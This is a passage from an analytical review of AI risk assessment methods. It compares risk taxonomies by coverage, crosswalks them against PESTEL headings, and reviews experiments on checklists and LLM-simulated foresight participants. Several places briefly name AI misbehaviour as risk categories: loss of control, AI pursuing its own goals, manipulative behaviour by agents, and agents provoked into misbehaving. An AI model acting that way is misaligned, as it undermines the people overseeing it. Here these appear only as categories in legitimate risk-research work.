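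Analysts can reduce the number of paths they examine. Touzet and colleagues recommend using the scenarios to decide which paths probably contribute most to the overall risk, and estimating those first. Working backward from a severe harm also avoids the many chains that end in a minor one. But both shortcuts have the same weakness as searching only for severe risks, because they require an early guess at severity. There is also no clear point at which to stop. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors decide when they have examined an aspect enough, as long as they write down their reasons.

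Evidence for the links is also often thin. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how well countries could withstand harm from AI, and note that causal links are particularly hard to map when data on past shocks is sparse. A detailed chain may then seem more likely than it is. If each of the six links in the loan chain had a 70% chance of following from the one before, a faulty update would lead to the credit shock only about 12% of the time.

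Results also depend on where the analyst starts. Chin starts the environmental path with energy-intensive data centres, follows it through carbon-intensive electricity to environmental harm, and classes the risk as linear. Schön and colleagues start with AI's place in the economy and find feedback loops. Both studies trace causes, but only the second looks beyond data centres. Analysts can address this by using several starting points and tracing both forward from causes and backward from harms. For example, someone who started with rising emissions from deliveries and worked backward could reach route planning without considering data centres.

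Tracing still needs categories, because assessors need a list from which to choose several starting points. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors begin by scanning a taxonomy, but warn that assessors may fixate on its categories and examples and overlook unconventional risks. The techniques that Touzet and colleagues review include preliminary hazard analysis, which uses checklists and expert judgement to find hazards early in a design.

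Supporters of tracing can accept this, because they object to ending the search with the list. A list can include kinds of connection as well as kinds of harm. Alongside the six PESTEL headings, a checklist could include questions such as "Who else uses this model?" and "Do its decisions change the data it will learn from?" The first question would have led a team to the banks' shared model, and the second to the feedback loop that turned a software error into a credit shock.

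## How the frameworks compare in coverage

Before a team adds questions to a checklist, it needs to know what the checklist leaves out. The usual way to find out is to set the checklist beside another list and count how many of the other list's categories it addresses. Much of the disagreement between the four views is about what each method leaves out, and a count looks like a fair way to settle it. The measure is:

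coverage = categories in the reference list that the framework addresses ÷ all categories in the reference list

The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends on which list serves as the reference and on what counts as addressing a category.

### One pair of frameworks, measured both ways

Slattery and colleagues judge that the taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues covers 18 of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, or 75%. The six it lacks are toxic content, unequal performance across groups, loss of privacy, false or misleading information, fraud, and the devaluation of human effort.

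Now take the 13 systemic risks as the reference list. Comparing the two sets of definitions (a fresh comparison, not a published result) gives nine risks with a clear counterpart in the Repository: control, democracy, discrimination, environment, governance, information, power, security and warfare. The Repository covers the other four only in part:

- economy: it covers jobs and inequality, but none of its 24 definitions mentions the financial system;
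- fundamental rights: it has subdomains for privacy and discrimination, but none for rights in general;
- harms to non-humans: it covers AI that might be able to suffer, but not animals;
- irreversible change: it covers weaker social ties and a more uniform culture, but not whether a society could undo the damage.

The Repository covers 13 of 13 (100%) if partial matches count and 9 of 13 (69%) if only full matches count. The first figure is higher than the smaller taxonomy's 75% and the second is lower. Comparing the 69% with the 75% would be unfair, though, because Slattery and colleagues give credit for a subdomain if even one entry falls under it, and a stricter rule would lower the 75% as well.

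The 75% figure is also less reliable than it seems, because it almost certainly counts the taxonomy's separate list of 50 risk sources as well as its 13 risks. The taxonomy gets credit for the subdomains on opaque models, overreliance on AI and weak security in AI systems, which appear in the list of sources but not among the 13 risks. Counting only the 13 risks would lower coverage to about 11 of the 24 subdomains, or 46%.

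The taxonomy also gets no credit for the Repository's subdomain "False or misleading information", even though one of its 50 sources is that AI models "may generate false or misleading information". This is probably because the Repository's team files each entry under a single subdomain, and this entry also fits "Lack of capability or robustness". With credit for both, the score would be 19 of 24, or 79%. The same taxonomy could therefore score from 46% to 79% against the same reference list, depending on decisions that the percentage doesn't show.

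### A crosswalk of four lists

A crosswalk maps the categories of one framework onto those of another, showing which ones correspond, which a coverage percentage does not. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) puts the categories of the Repository, the systemic risk taxonomy and two other frameworks into one table, but does not show which categories correspond. Matching them is awkward because the lists contain different kinds of things. The OECD's entries in that table are qualities an AI system should have, such as accountability, whereas the systemic risk taxonomy lists harms.

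According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), most existing crosswalks pay too little attention to differences between frameworks, including their legal status and what they mean by risk. A mapping can then fail without anyone noticing. For example, "loss of control" in the EU's Code of Practice and "AI pursuing its own goals" in the Repository cover similar risks. But the first is a duty for companies that have signed the Code, while the second is a label for what authors have written, so reading everything under that label would not fulfil the duty.

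The crosswalk below was made for this comparison, and none of the frameworks' authors has endorsed it. Each category appears once, next to the PESTEL heading that best fits its definition, with any other reasonable heading in brackets. The last column contains the Code's five broad types of risk and its four specified risks, but not the examples that companies must consider in their open search.

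| PESTEL heading | Uuk and colleagues' 13 risks | The Repository's 24 subdomains | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Democracy; information (or social); power (or economic); security (or technological); warfare (or technological) | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; pollution of the information ecosystem (or social); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (or technological); concentration of power (or economic) | Type: public security. Specified: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (or technological); harmful manipulation (or social) |
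| Economic | Economy | Inequality and worse jobs; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (or social); devaluation of human effort (or social); competitive dynamics (or political) | None |
| Social | Discrimination; irreversible change | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups; overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | Type: public health |
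| Technological | None | Security vulnerabilities and attacks; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; false or misleading information (or social) | Type: safety (or social). Specified: cyber offence (or political) |
| Environmental | Environment | Environmental harm | None |
| Legal | Fundamental rights (or social); governance (or political) | Loss of privacy (or social); governance failure (or political) | Type: fundamental rights (or social) |
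| No clear place | Control; harms to non-humans | AI pursuing its own goals; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | Type: society as a whole. Specified: loss of control |

Nine of the 24 subdomains could go under a second PESTEL heading and three have no clear place, so the placement of half the list is uncertain. This is partly because the lists' own categories overlap. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes its five types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping".

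The technological cell is blank for the 13 systemic risks because Uuk and colleagues treat technical faults as sources of risk. The Code's economic and environmental cells are blank because it mentions those subjects only among the examples for the open search. The Code's four specified risks cover only the political and technological headings. Adding its types of risk raises the coverage to four of the six PESTEL headings, and adding the examples raises it to all six. People who disagree about whether the Code neglects the environment may therefore disagree about which of its lists to count.

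### Crowded headings and homeless risks

The crosswalk places five subdomains under "technological" and only one under "environmental". A workshop group could easily raise the technological count to eight. It would probably add loss of control and multi-agent risks because no other heading fits them better, and it could reasonably add the subdomain covering weapons and cyberattacks. If each heading gets 20 minutes, that leaves two and a half minutes for each of the eight technological subdomains and all 20 for the environmental one.

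AI researchers have divided failures of AI systems into many subdomains because they study them, and have left environmental harm as one. Having eight times as many technological subdomains therefore does not mean there are eight times as many technological risks. The rebound effects and the support for fossil fuel extraction that Schön and colleagues describe would fall in the same subdomain as the electricity used by data centres. An energy researcher would probably have divided environmental harm further and merged some of the technical categories.

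Loss of control and AI welfare have no place in PESTEL because its headings divide up human society. The headings work best for harm that reaches people through one recognisable part of that society. Loss of control could affect government, the economy and physical safety together, and a reader using the headings would have no reason to think of it before any of that happens. The headings also wouldn't lead a reader to consider AI welfare, where the AI system itself could be harmed.

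Multi-agent risks are hard to place in a PESTEL checklist because they can fit several categories. Slattery and colleagues describe driving models that had learned either American or Indian customs for making way for emergency vehicles. All the models aimed to clear the road, but they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. One person could list this under technological risks as a software problem, another under social risks as a clash of customs, and another under legal risks as a gap in traffic law. If the AI systems were setting prices instead, a group would probably think of the economic category first.

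A risk filed under the wrong PESTEL heading is still on the list, but only if someone has thought of it. PESTEL's coverage of 21 of the 24 subdomains in this crosswalk is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what a workshop would find, because the crosswalk starts from risks that other people have already described. It is much easier to find a heading for a known risk than to think of the risk from the heading. For example, "Economic" can include the devaluation of artists' work, but a group looking at the word might list only wages and prices.

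### Fifteen categories for AI agents at work

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, built their own reference list. Their study, from August 2026, concerns AI agents at work, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and take actions with some independence. They built a taxonomy of the risks and then checked how well ten established classifications covered it. They made the taxonomy in four steps:

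1. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what workers do.
2. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write up to five scenarios of what could go wrong with each task. The prompt told it to consider the technology, the people working with it and the wider consequences. This produced 8,356 scenarios.
3. They added 222 reported workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study in which researchers had deliberately provoked AI agents into misbehaving, for a total of 8,589.
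4. They matched the scenarios to an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks with 12 categories. They looked for themes among the scenarios that did not fit, and added categories and subcategories for them.

The result has 15 categories in four groups: errors by the agent, harm to people, harm to the organisation and harm to society. For each category, La Malfa and colleagues judged whether each of the ten classifications matched it fully, partially or not at all. The ten included the Repository, the Cooperative AI Foundation's study of multi-agent risks, and AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies.

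The older classifications covered harm to people and society well, but covered harm to the organisation that uses the agent poorly. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, seven covered physical risks, seven covered risks to the functioning of society, and six covered psychological and social risks. None fully covered operational or strategic failures. Eight did not cover operational failures at all, and seven did not cover strategic ones. Only two fully covered erroneous actions, such as an agent misreading a situation and giving bad advice, and six did not cover defective outputs at all.

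Only two classifications, the Repository and the multi-agent study, fully covered manipulative behaviour by the agent itself. The other eight either treated deception as something people do with AI or left it out. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the difference to the first two being built specifically for AI agents, but the Repository covers AI of every kind.

The way the study built its reference list favoured this result. The study started from job tasks, which are a good place to look for harms to an employer. It then created new categories for whatever an existing taxonomy could not hold, so similar taxonomies were likely to miss some of them too. Many of the ten taxonomies were also never meant to cover a company's internal problems, such as a bad strategy, and leaving these out is not a failure in a taxonomy of harms to society.

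The new workplace taxonomy also has gaps when compared with the Repository's subdomains, since none of its 15 headings names AI welfare, privacy or concentration of power. Only 34 of its 8,356 generated scenarios (0.4%) concerned the functioning of society, and another 30 concerned the environment. None concerned geopolitics or security, so that category rests entirely on reported incidents. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the small number of societal scenarios to their method, which asked about one task at a time.

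Some of the missing business risks still matter when looking for systemic ones. In the loan example, the faulty update is an operational failure for each bank, and it leads to a credit shock because most banks share it. A team that excludes operational failures because it sees them as each company's own concern may never ask how many companies would fail at the same time.

The study also shows how a broad category can make coverage look better than it is. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to sort five scenarios each using three taxonomies, and to report when no category fitted. With the Repository's seven domains, the workers found a suitable category 96.9% of the time, almost as often as with the new taxonomy (97.7%). But 52% of their choices fell in one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Many of the scenarios may have belonged there, since errors by agents were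 common in the collection, but a category that fits half of all cases does little to distinguish them. A family doctor in the study noted that the Repository drew attention to the technical failure behind a wrong prescription rather than to the danger for the patient.

### Why the scores shift

Finer categories usually lower a framework's coverage score. For the Repository, Slattery and colleagues scored the same documents at two levels of detail. On average, a document covers 67% of the seven domains but only about a third of the 24 subdomains. A document with one remark about carbon emissions counts as covering the domain "Socioeconomic and environmental harm", but it covers only one of that domain's six subdomains.

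The level of detail can also change which framework scores highest. The table gives the scores for five of the Repository's source documents, including a 2024 document by NIST, the US standards agency, and a 2023 paper by GO-Science.

| Framework | Share of 7 domains | Share of 24 subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 100% | 75% |
| GO-Science, 2023 | 57% | 50% |
| AIR 2024 | 71% | 46% |
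| NIST, 2024 | 100% | 42% |
| Chin | 57% | 21% |

NIST's document addresses every domain, but often only one subdomain within it. GO-Science's document leaves out three domains but covers most of the others thoroughly, so it includes more subdomains overall. Someone who wants a first overview might reasonably prefer NIST's document, while someone already working on job losses might prefer GO-Science's.

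A long list does not guarantee a high score either. AIR 2024 distinguishes 314 types of risk, yet it covers fewer than half of the Repository's subdomains and has nothing in the domain on AI system safety. If AIR's 314 types were the reference list instead, most general frameworks would probably score very badly, because few are nearly as detailed. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which reviews existing taxonomies from the standpoint of people who audit AI systems, counts the work of sorting risks into so many types as one of AIR's drawbacks.

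Coverage scores also fall when the reference list grows. The framework by Gabriel and colleagues, which MIT CSAIL called the most comprehensive in 2024, covered 16 of the 23 subdomains at the time, or 70%. It still covers 16, but its score fell to 67% when multi-agent risks were added to the list. A company that tracks its own coverage from year to year could see the same drop and wrongly conclude that its risk assessments were getting worse.

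Splitting a category has a similar effect. If the single subdomain for multi-agent risks were split into failed coordination, conflict and collusion between AI systems, there would be 26 subdomains. Coverage by the Cooperative AI Foundation's study would rise from 1 of 24 (4%) to 3 of 26 (12%). Coverage by Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy would fall from 75% to 69% (18 of 26) if its brief treatment of multi-agent risks counted towards only one of the three.

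The two frameworks get the same credit for multi-agent risks, although Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy has only a few one-sentence entries that come close to the subject, such as one on harm from interactions between AI components. Coverage records only whether a framework mentions a subject, so a sentence counts as much as a chapter, and explaining how risks arise or combine gets no credit. Chin's 21% reflects the six risks chosen as examples and ignores the pathways and the seven dimensions, which are the paper's main contribution. Frameworks based on causal tracing will always score badly on a measure that counts categories, because they mainly add links between categories.

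Coverage scores also weight every category equally. The Repository's definition of toxic content includes profanity, so adding profanity raises a framework's score as much as adding biological weapons. Supporters of a short list can fairly reply that a low score is intentional. The Code's four specified risks match about four of the 13 systemic risks (31%) and about three of the Repository's 24 subdomains (13%), because weapons and cyberattacks share a subdomain. Deciding whether four is too few requires judging how severe the missing risks are and whether anyone else is dealing with them, which neither percentage measures.

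A coverage figure is more useful when the missing categories are listed with it. A bank can't tell from "75%" alone that it needs to add fraud to its list.

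## Whether lists and prompts help people find more risks

Coverage scores can't show whether people who search with a list find real risks that they would otherwise miss. For example, a bank can fill a gap in its checklist by adding fraud, but its staff may still not think of a way to defraud its own loan model. Experiments can at least partly test whether a list helps. Researchers have run relevant experiments with students choosing a business school, programmers checking code and managers of software projects. A more recent study covers systemic AI risks, but it mainly compares people with simulated participants.

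### What a fair test needs

Suppose a company asks ten employees to look for AI risks using the PESTEL headings and ten others to look without them, and the first group produces a longer list. The headings may not be the reason. If employees chose their own group, the more motivated ones may have chosen the PESTEL group. If that group had two hours and the other had thirty minutes, the extra time could explain the difference. The extra entries could also be duplicates, or things that could never happen.

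A fair test therefore assigns people at random to search with or without a list, gives both groups the same time, and compares their findings with an independent standard of what there was to find. That standard is the hardest part to establish. Researchers can plant known faults in software and count how many each person finds. They can also ask participants about something they know better than anyone else, such as their own goals.

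Neither works for harm that AI might do to a society in ten years' time. The best available substitute is to pool every risk the groups found and have experts judge each one without knowing where it came from. The resulting standard is a list of plausible risks, some of which may not be real, and it omits any risk that nobody in the experiment thought of.

### How much people miss without a list

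Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out when they work from memory. They studied objectives, the things a person wants from a decision, rather than risks. In their first study, 62 business students wrote down everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. The students then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of 28, and marked which ones they had already written down. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them.

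Many of the missing objectives were important. About 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. In the third study, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think and could ask others for ideas. They still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves.

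If people forget half of what they want from their own careers, they probably also miss many of the ways a new technology could harm a society. But every participant saw the master list, so the studies have no comparison group. They show that people recognise more than they recall, though some students may have ticked objectives just because they sounded sensible. A team reading the Repository's 24 subdomains can also recognise only the dangers that someone has already listed there.

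### Headings produced longer lists

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, the same researchers (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) tested ways to help people list more objectives. They first examined why people miss so many. They asked 94 students to list what mattered to them in choosing a poster, showed them a master list, and asked why they had left things out. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described not thinking hard enough.

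Bond and colleagues also sorted the objectives from each of their earlier studies into four categories. In one study, participants thought of 2.60 objectives on average in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. The researchers calculated that random forgetting would produce 1.84 and 1.36. The wider gap suggests that people skip whole areas, which is the problem PESTEL is meant to solve. But the gap is partly an artefact, because the researchers ranked each person's categories by how many objectives the person had thought of, and even random forgetting would leave everyone with a best and a worst category.

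In the most relevant experiment, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a programme. One group wrote on blank lines, and another wrote under five headings: professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs and "other". A third group started with four examples. All the students then went through the master list.

| Help given | Objectives written down | Relevant objectives missed |
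|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 10.5 (adjusted for the examples) | 10.8 |

Students given headings wrote 38% more entries than students given blank lines, but missed just as many objectives. According to Bond and colleagues, the headings made the lists more specific but not more complete. One student might write "higher salary" and "bigger bonus" where another wrote "better pay". Judged only by the number of entries, the headings would have looked like a success. A facilitator using PESTEL could make the same mistake by counting sticky notes without checking whether the additional notes describe additional risks.

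Another experiment separated the effect of headings from the effect of trying again. Each of 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average. The researchers then randomly gave each student one of six instructions for a second attempt. Five included a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

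| Instruction for the second attempt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list, with no warning | 0.55 |
| Warning only | 2.77 |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, and four headings | 3.56 |

Most of the improvement came from telling people that their list was incomplete. People who also received headings added about 0.8 more objectives on average than those who received only the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. With roughly fifty people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from headings. The results again depend on counting entries, which had been misleading in the previous experiment, but students rated the objectives they added as highly as their original ones.

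Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write a list on their own, then try to double its length, then turn to categories, and consult a ready-made list last, if one exists. They also recommend that everyone in a group finish their own list before any discussion. GO-Science's driver-mapping workshop instead puts people into groups with PESTEL headings from the start. This saves time, but participants can't find out what they would have thought of without the headings.

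### Blind spots that a list can create

The students who received examples did worse than those who received no help, missing 10.8 relevant objectives compared with 7.9. Psychologists had already found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The examples may have worsened this effect by keeping students thinking about prestige, since three of the four were the school's reputation, its ranking and the reputation of its faculty. A more varied set might do less harm.

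This matters for the EU's rules, which depend heavily on examples. Someone who reads about cyberattacks and biological weapons in Recital 110 before looking for risks may think mainly of other attacks and weapons. The Code of Practice gives a wider range of examples, from public mental health to animal welfare, which should reduce this narrowing. A company could reduce it further by having its staff look for risks before they read the Code's appendix.

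Du, Keil and colleagues (2007), in *Attention-shaping tools, expertise, and perceived control in IT project risk assessment*, found a similar problem in a role-playing experiment with 118 experts on IT projects and 140 novices. They gave some participants a tool that directed attention to certain risks. The tool helped participants with little expertise notice the risks it covered, but made them more likely to overlook others. This is a concern for PESTEL, which its supporters recommend partly because beginners can use it. However, PESTEL's six headings are much broader than a list of project risks, so they may lead users to overlook less.

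People are also poor at noticing gaps in a list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of research from 1978, studied how people judge fault trees, which are diagrams of what could go wrong, and found that participants were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. If a fault tree for the credit shock in the loan example had no branch for a shared supplier, most readers would probably not notice. Asking people whether a list looks complete is therefore a weak check.

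*Fault trees* also found that people considered part of a problem more important when it was presented as two branches instead of one. Readers of AI taxonomies may therefore take technical failures more seriously than environmental harm simply because the taxonomies split technical failures into more categories.

### Telling people where to look

Software security allows a stricter test, because researchers can put known flaws in a program. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a code change. Of these, 71% had worked as developers for at least three years. The two kinds of flaw in the experiment were an error message that reveals sensitive information and a weak encryption method.

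The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and told another of their interest in security problems. They told the remaining two the same and also had them work through a checklist. One of these groups used a general checklist adapted from a guide by the security foundation OWASP, and the other used a short one tailored to the code and its flaws.

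Reviewers who were told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the flaws. Neither checklist significantly improved on this, although the tailored one pointed to the flaws in the code. Braz and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which computer science students wrote software that stores passwords. No student stored the passwords securely when the task did not mention security, but twelve did so at least partly when it asked for a secure solution.

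The result fits that of the internship experiment, where the warning helped more than the headings did. It can also support PESTEL, because an instruction to think about security resembles a single heading. Naming that neglected subject made a large difference, while a detailed list under it made little difference. On this reading, PESTEL's six broad headings could provide most of the benefit of a long taxonomy.

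PESTEL headings may help teams less than the security prompt helped the reviewers. Developers generally know what a security flaw looks like, but a team without environmental knowledge may think of far fewer risks when it reads the word "environmental". The team must also divide its attention among six headings, whereas the reviewers had to concentrate on one subject. Other research on checklists for inspecting software is mixed. Among the studies that Braz and colleagues review, one with students found that a checklist uncovered more problems, while three found no significant difference from unguided reading.

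Finding a risk may also not change what people do. *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception and decision-making* (Keil, Li and colleagues, 2008) suggests that checklists help software project managers identify more risks, but that the number they identify does not significantly correlate with their decisions. Du and colleagues, however, found that their tool affected both perceptions and decisions. One possible explanation for both results is that a single alarming risk can matter more to a manager than ten minor ones.

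### A Futures Wheel with simulated participants

The most detailed evidence on AI risks comes from Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They examined whether language models could find systemic risks that people overlook, and used the Futures Wheel to organise the search.

Participants in a Futures Wheel start with a change and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" Their answers are the first-order consequences. They ask the same question about each answer to get second-order consequences, and usually repeat the step to get third-order ones. For a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, a first-order consequence could be that mourners talk to it for hours a day, a second-order consequence that they see less of their friends, and a third-order consequence that loneliness becomes a burden on health services. In the version that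 Fröhling and colleagues used, participants in the third round also connect the chain back to the AI use and describe its effect on society.

They chose four uses of AI at different stages of development:

- a chatbot companion for lonely people, which already exists on a large scale;
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, which companies were testing in homes;
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead family member, which was in small trials;
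- a "death app" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying, which was only an idea.

The simulated participants were six copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each was given a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The attitudes were meant to balance the output, because in a pilot without them, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks rather than benefits. Each copy generated consequences without access to the others' answers, then sorted its own into risks and benefits. Another model removed duplicates.

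Fröhling and colleagues ran this process 30 times for each use. A run produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the use, which amounted to 27 to 47 separate risks.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each filled in a Futures Wheel online. Forty-eight of them worked without help, and the other 36 could discuss ideas with an AI model or have it suggest consequences. If the researchers spread people evenly, each group had six people per use, the same as the number of agents. Another 170 domain experts then rated the agents' risks, and 120 more rated the risks that people had found. Seven specialists, whom the researchers call domain leaders, rated risks from both sources and gave interviews about the three less mature uses. None of the raters knew whether a risk came from a person or a model.

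### Broader risks, in vaguer terms

The domain experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, and the leaders judged about 75% to be. For risks from people who had worked without help, the share was mostly between 12% and 43%, depending on the group and the use. The agents wrote about courts around the world being overloaded with disputes over griefbots, while participants wrote about loneliness or job losses.

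Part of this difference probably comes from the instructions. In the third round, the agents received a definition of a systemic consequence adapted from the EU's Code, and the raters also had a definition of systemic risk. A model that follows instructions well will write about international markets and society at large, whether or not a griefbot could have much effect on them. One leader asked whether griefbots could really cause a collapse of social cohesion. Others set risks aside for being vague or for applying to any use of AI, as data breaches do.

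The domain experts still found the agents' risks fairly plausible, giving them average scores between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5 for the three less mature uses. Unaided people's risks scored between 3.6 and 4.1. The agents' risks seemed somewhat more severe, but raters said they would have to learn much more before they could work with them. For the toy and the death app, raters also found the unaided people's risks more specific.

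The ratings measure opinion, so they can't show that the agents found more real risks. The average novelty score for each use was just below the midpoint of the scale, so the ratings don't show that the agents' ideas were new either.

The leaders described the agents' lists as comprehensive, and some said that a ready-made list spared them from starting with a blank page. Yet they added 19 risks of their own, including a grey market in drugs for assisted dying and a child telling the toy about abuse without any adult ever hearing of it. So the lists were incomplete even though the leaders had found them comprehensive, as the experiments with fault trees would lead one to expect. Reading the lists may have prompted some of the 19 or kept the leaders from thinking of others, but we can't tell which from the interviews because nobody asked similar specialists to start without a list.

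### How evenly the risks spread over PESTEL

Fröhling and colleagues used PESTEL only after the search, to measure how varied the risks were. They had another model, OpenAI's o3, place each risk under one of the six headings, and then calculated the normalised Shannon index. If *p*₁ to *p*₆ are the shares of risks under each heading, the index is:

H = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₆ ln *p*₆) ÷ ln 6

The index is 0 if all the risks fall under one heading and 1 if they are spread evenly over all six. A heading with no risks adds nothing to the index. If thirty risks are split 20, 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0, the index is about 0.55. An even split over only four headings gives about 0.77, although it also leaves two headings empty.

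The table gives the number of risks the researchers sorted from each source, followed by the index. They report no figures for people who had AI help on the chatbot companion.

| AI use | Agents | Laypeople alone | Experts alone | Laypeople with AI | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 25; 0.62 | 14; 0.28 | 30; 0.38 | – | – |
| AI toy | 27; 0.42 | 14; 0.50 | 10; 0.34 | 13; 0.15 | 23; 0.33 |
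| Griefbot | 32; 0.71 | 18; 0.24 | 17; 0.20 | 33; 0.45 | 33; 0.42 |
| Death app | 26; 0.76 | 20; 0.69 | 7; 0.53 | 23; 0.70 | 32; 0.64 |

The agents' risks were the most varied for every use except the toy, where laypeople working alone scored higher. But some of these lists are so short that a single entry can change the index a lot. The experts' ten risks for the toy were seven social and three economic. If the experts had also listed the toy's electricity use, the index would have risen from 0.34 to 0.48.

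These figures differ between the paper's text and its tables. According to the text, people working alone named no political or economic risks, but the tables include two political and thirteen economic ones. The text also gives a range of 7 to 17 risks per use for unaided experts, but the table for the chatbot companion has 30. The general pattern is clear enough, but small differences between groups deserve little weight.

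The index also can't show which heading is empty. A list spread evenly over five headings, with nothing under the sixth, would score 0.90. In this study's table, the empty heading was always the environmental one, which has none of the 397 risks from agents and people. The only environmental risk in the study came from the two leaders who discussed the toy. They pointed out that widespread use of AI toys could add to electronic waste.

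The choice of uses explains some of this. All four offer personal support, so social risks naturally dominate, and a study of AI in the oil industry would probably have produced a different pattern. Sorting each risk under a single heading may also have hidden some variety, because many of the agents' entries were chains that began in one domain and ended in another. Still, the toys are physical products and all four uses need computing power.

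Repeating the search did not fill the gap. The distribution of risks across the six headings barely changed between runs, with an average similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical. New risks became rare after about 20 runs, which could suggest that little remained to find. Fröhling and colleagues tried Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 for ten runs each, and these also produced almost no environmental consequences. All three models are now old, and newer ones may search more widely. But if thirty runs of one model share a blind spot, adding more runs of that model does not help.

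### What AI help did for human searchers

The comparison between people with and without AI help comes closest to testing whether an aid helps people find more risks. Experts found 23 risks for the toy with AI help and 10 without it, 33 and 17 for the griefbot, and 32 and 7 for the death app. Laypeople gained much less from AI help, except on the griefbot, and found one fewer risk for the toy with it than without it.

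The additional risks were not always more varied or more systemic. Variety roughly doubled for the griefbot but fell sharply among laypeople for the toy. The share of "systemic" ratings rose from 52% to 66% for the griefbot, stayed at 63% for the death app and fell from 68% to 54% for the toy. Participants could press a button to have the model generate consequences, so some of the additional risks may be the model's ideas rather than theirs. This matters if the aim is to help people think rather than only to get a longer list.

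### The trial that PESTEL still needs

Fröhling and colleagues suggest that future researchers could explicitly ask models for risks in each category of PESTEL or of a systemic risk taxonomy. This is an obvious next step from their results, because everyone except two leaders overlooked the environment, which has its own heading in PESTEL. A model asked for environmental risks will almost certainly list some, but it is unclear whether its answers would be useful or would just mention data centres every time.

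None of these experiments compared people searching for AI risks with and without the six PESTEL headings. In the internship experiment, most of the improvement came from warning people that they usually miss a lot. If a trial's comparison group got only a blank page, researchers could therefore attribute to PESTEL an improvement that came from trying harder. A trial could instead give one group the headings and the warning, and another only the warning, with the same time for both. A third group could use the Repository's subdomains. Experts who do not know which group found each risk would remove duplicates, judge which risks are plausible, and count how many of those each group missed, because the number of entries alone can mislead.

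The trial would have to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb for the number of participants per group, giving an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

participants per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If individuals' totals typically varied by five risks around the average, detecting an improvement of two risks would take about 100 people per group. But PESTEL is usually a group exercise, so each workshop counts as one participant. If workshops varied as much as individuals do, comparing two methods would take about 200 workshops, or 1,200 people with six in each workshop. Using language models instead would be far cheaper, but it would show only how the headings affect those models.

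## Whether listed risks are acknowledged, tested and addressed

A list that helps people find more risks makes society safer only if somebody then deals with those risks. Researchers have begun to check whether this happens for risks that already have a category, by looking at what companies say about them and how often anyone tests AI models for them.

### How 272 experts rated the 24 risks

A company may be right to ignore a minor risk, so it helps to know which risks are serious. Data are scarce for harms that have not happened yet, so researchers often ask experts instead. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see how the others answered and why, and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading each other's reasons can clear up misunderstandings about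 the question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to rate the Repository's 24 subdomains. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take practical and cost-effective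 ones.

The experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

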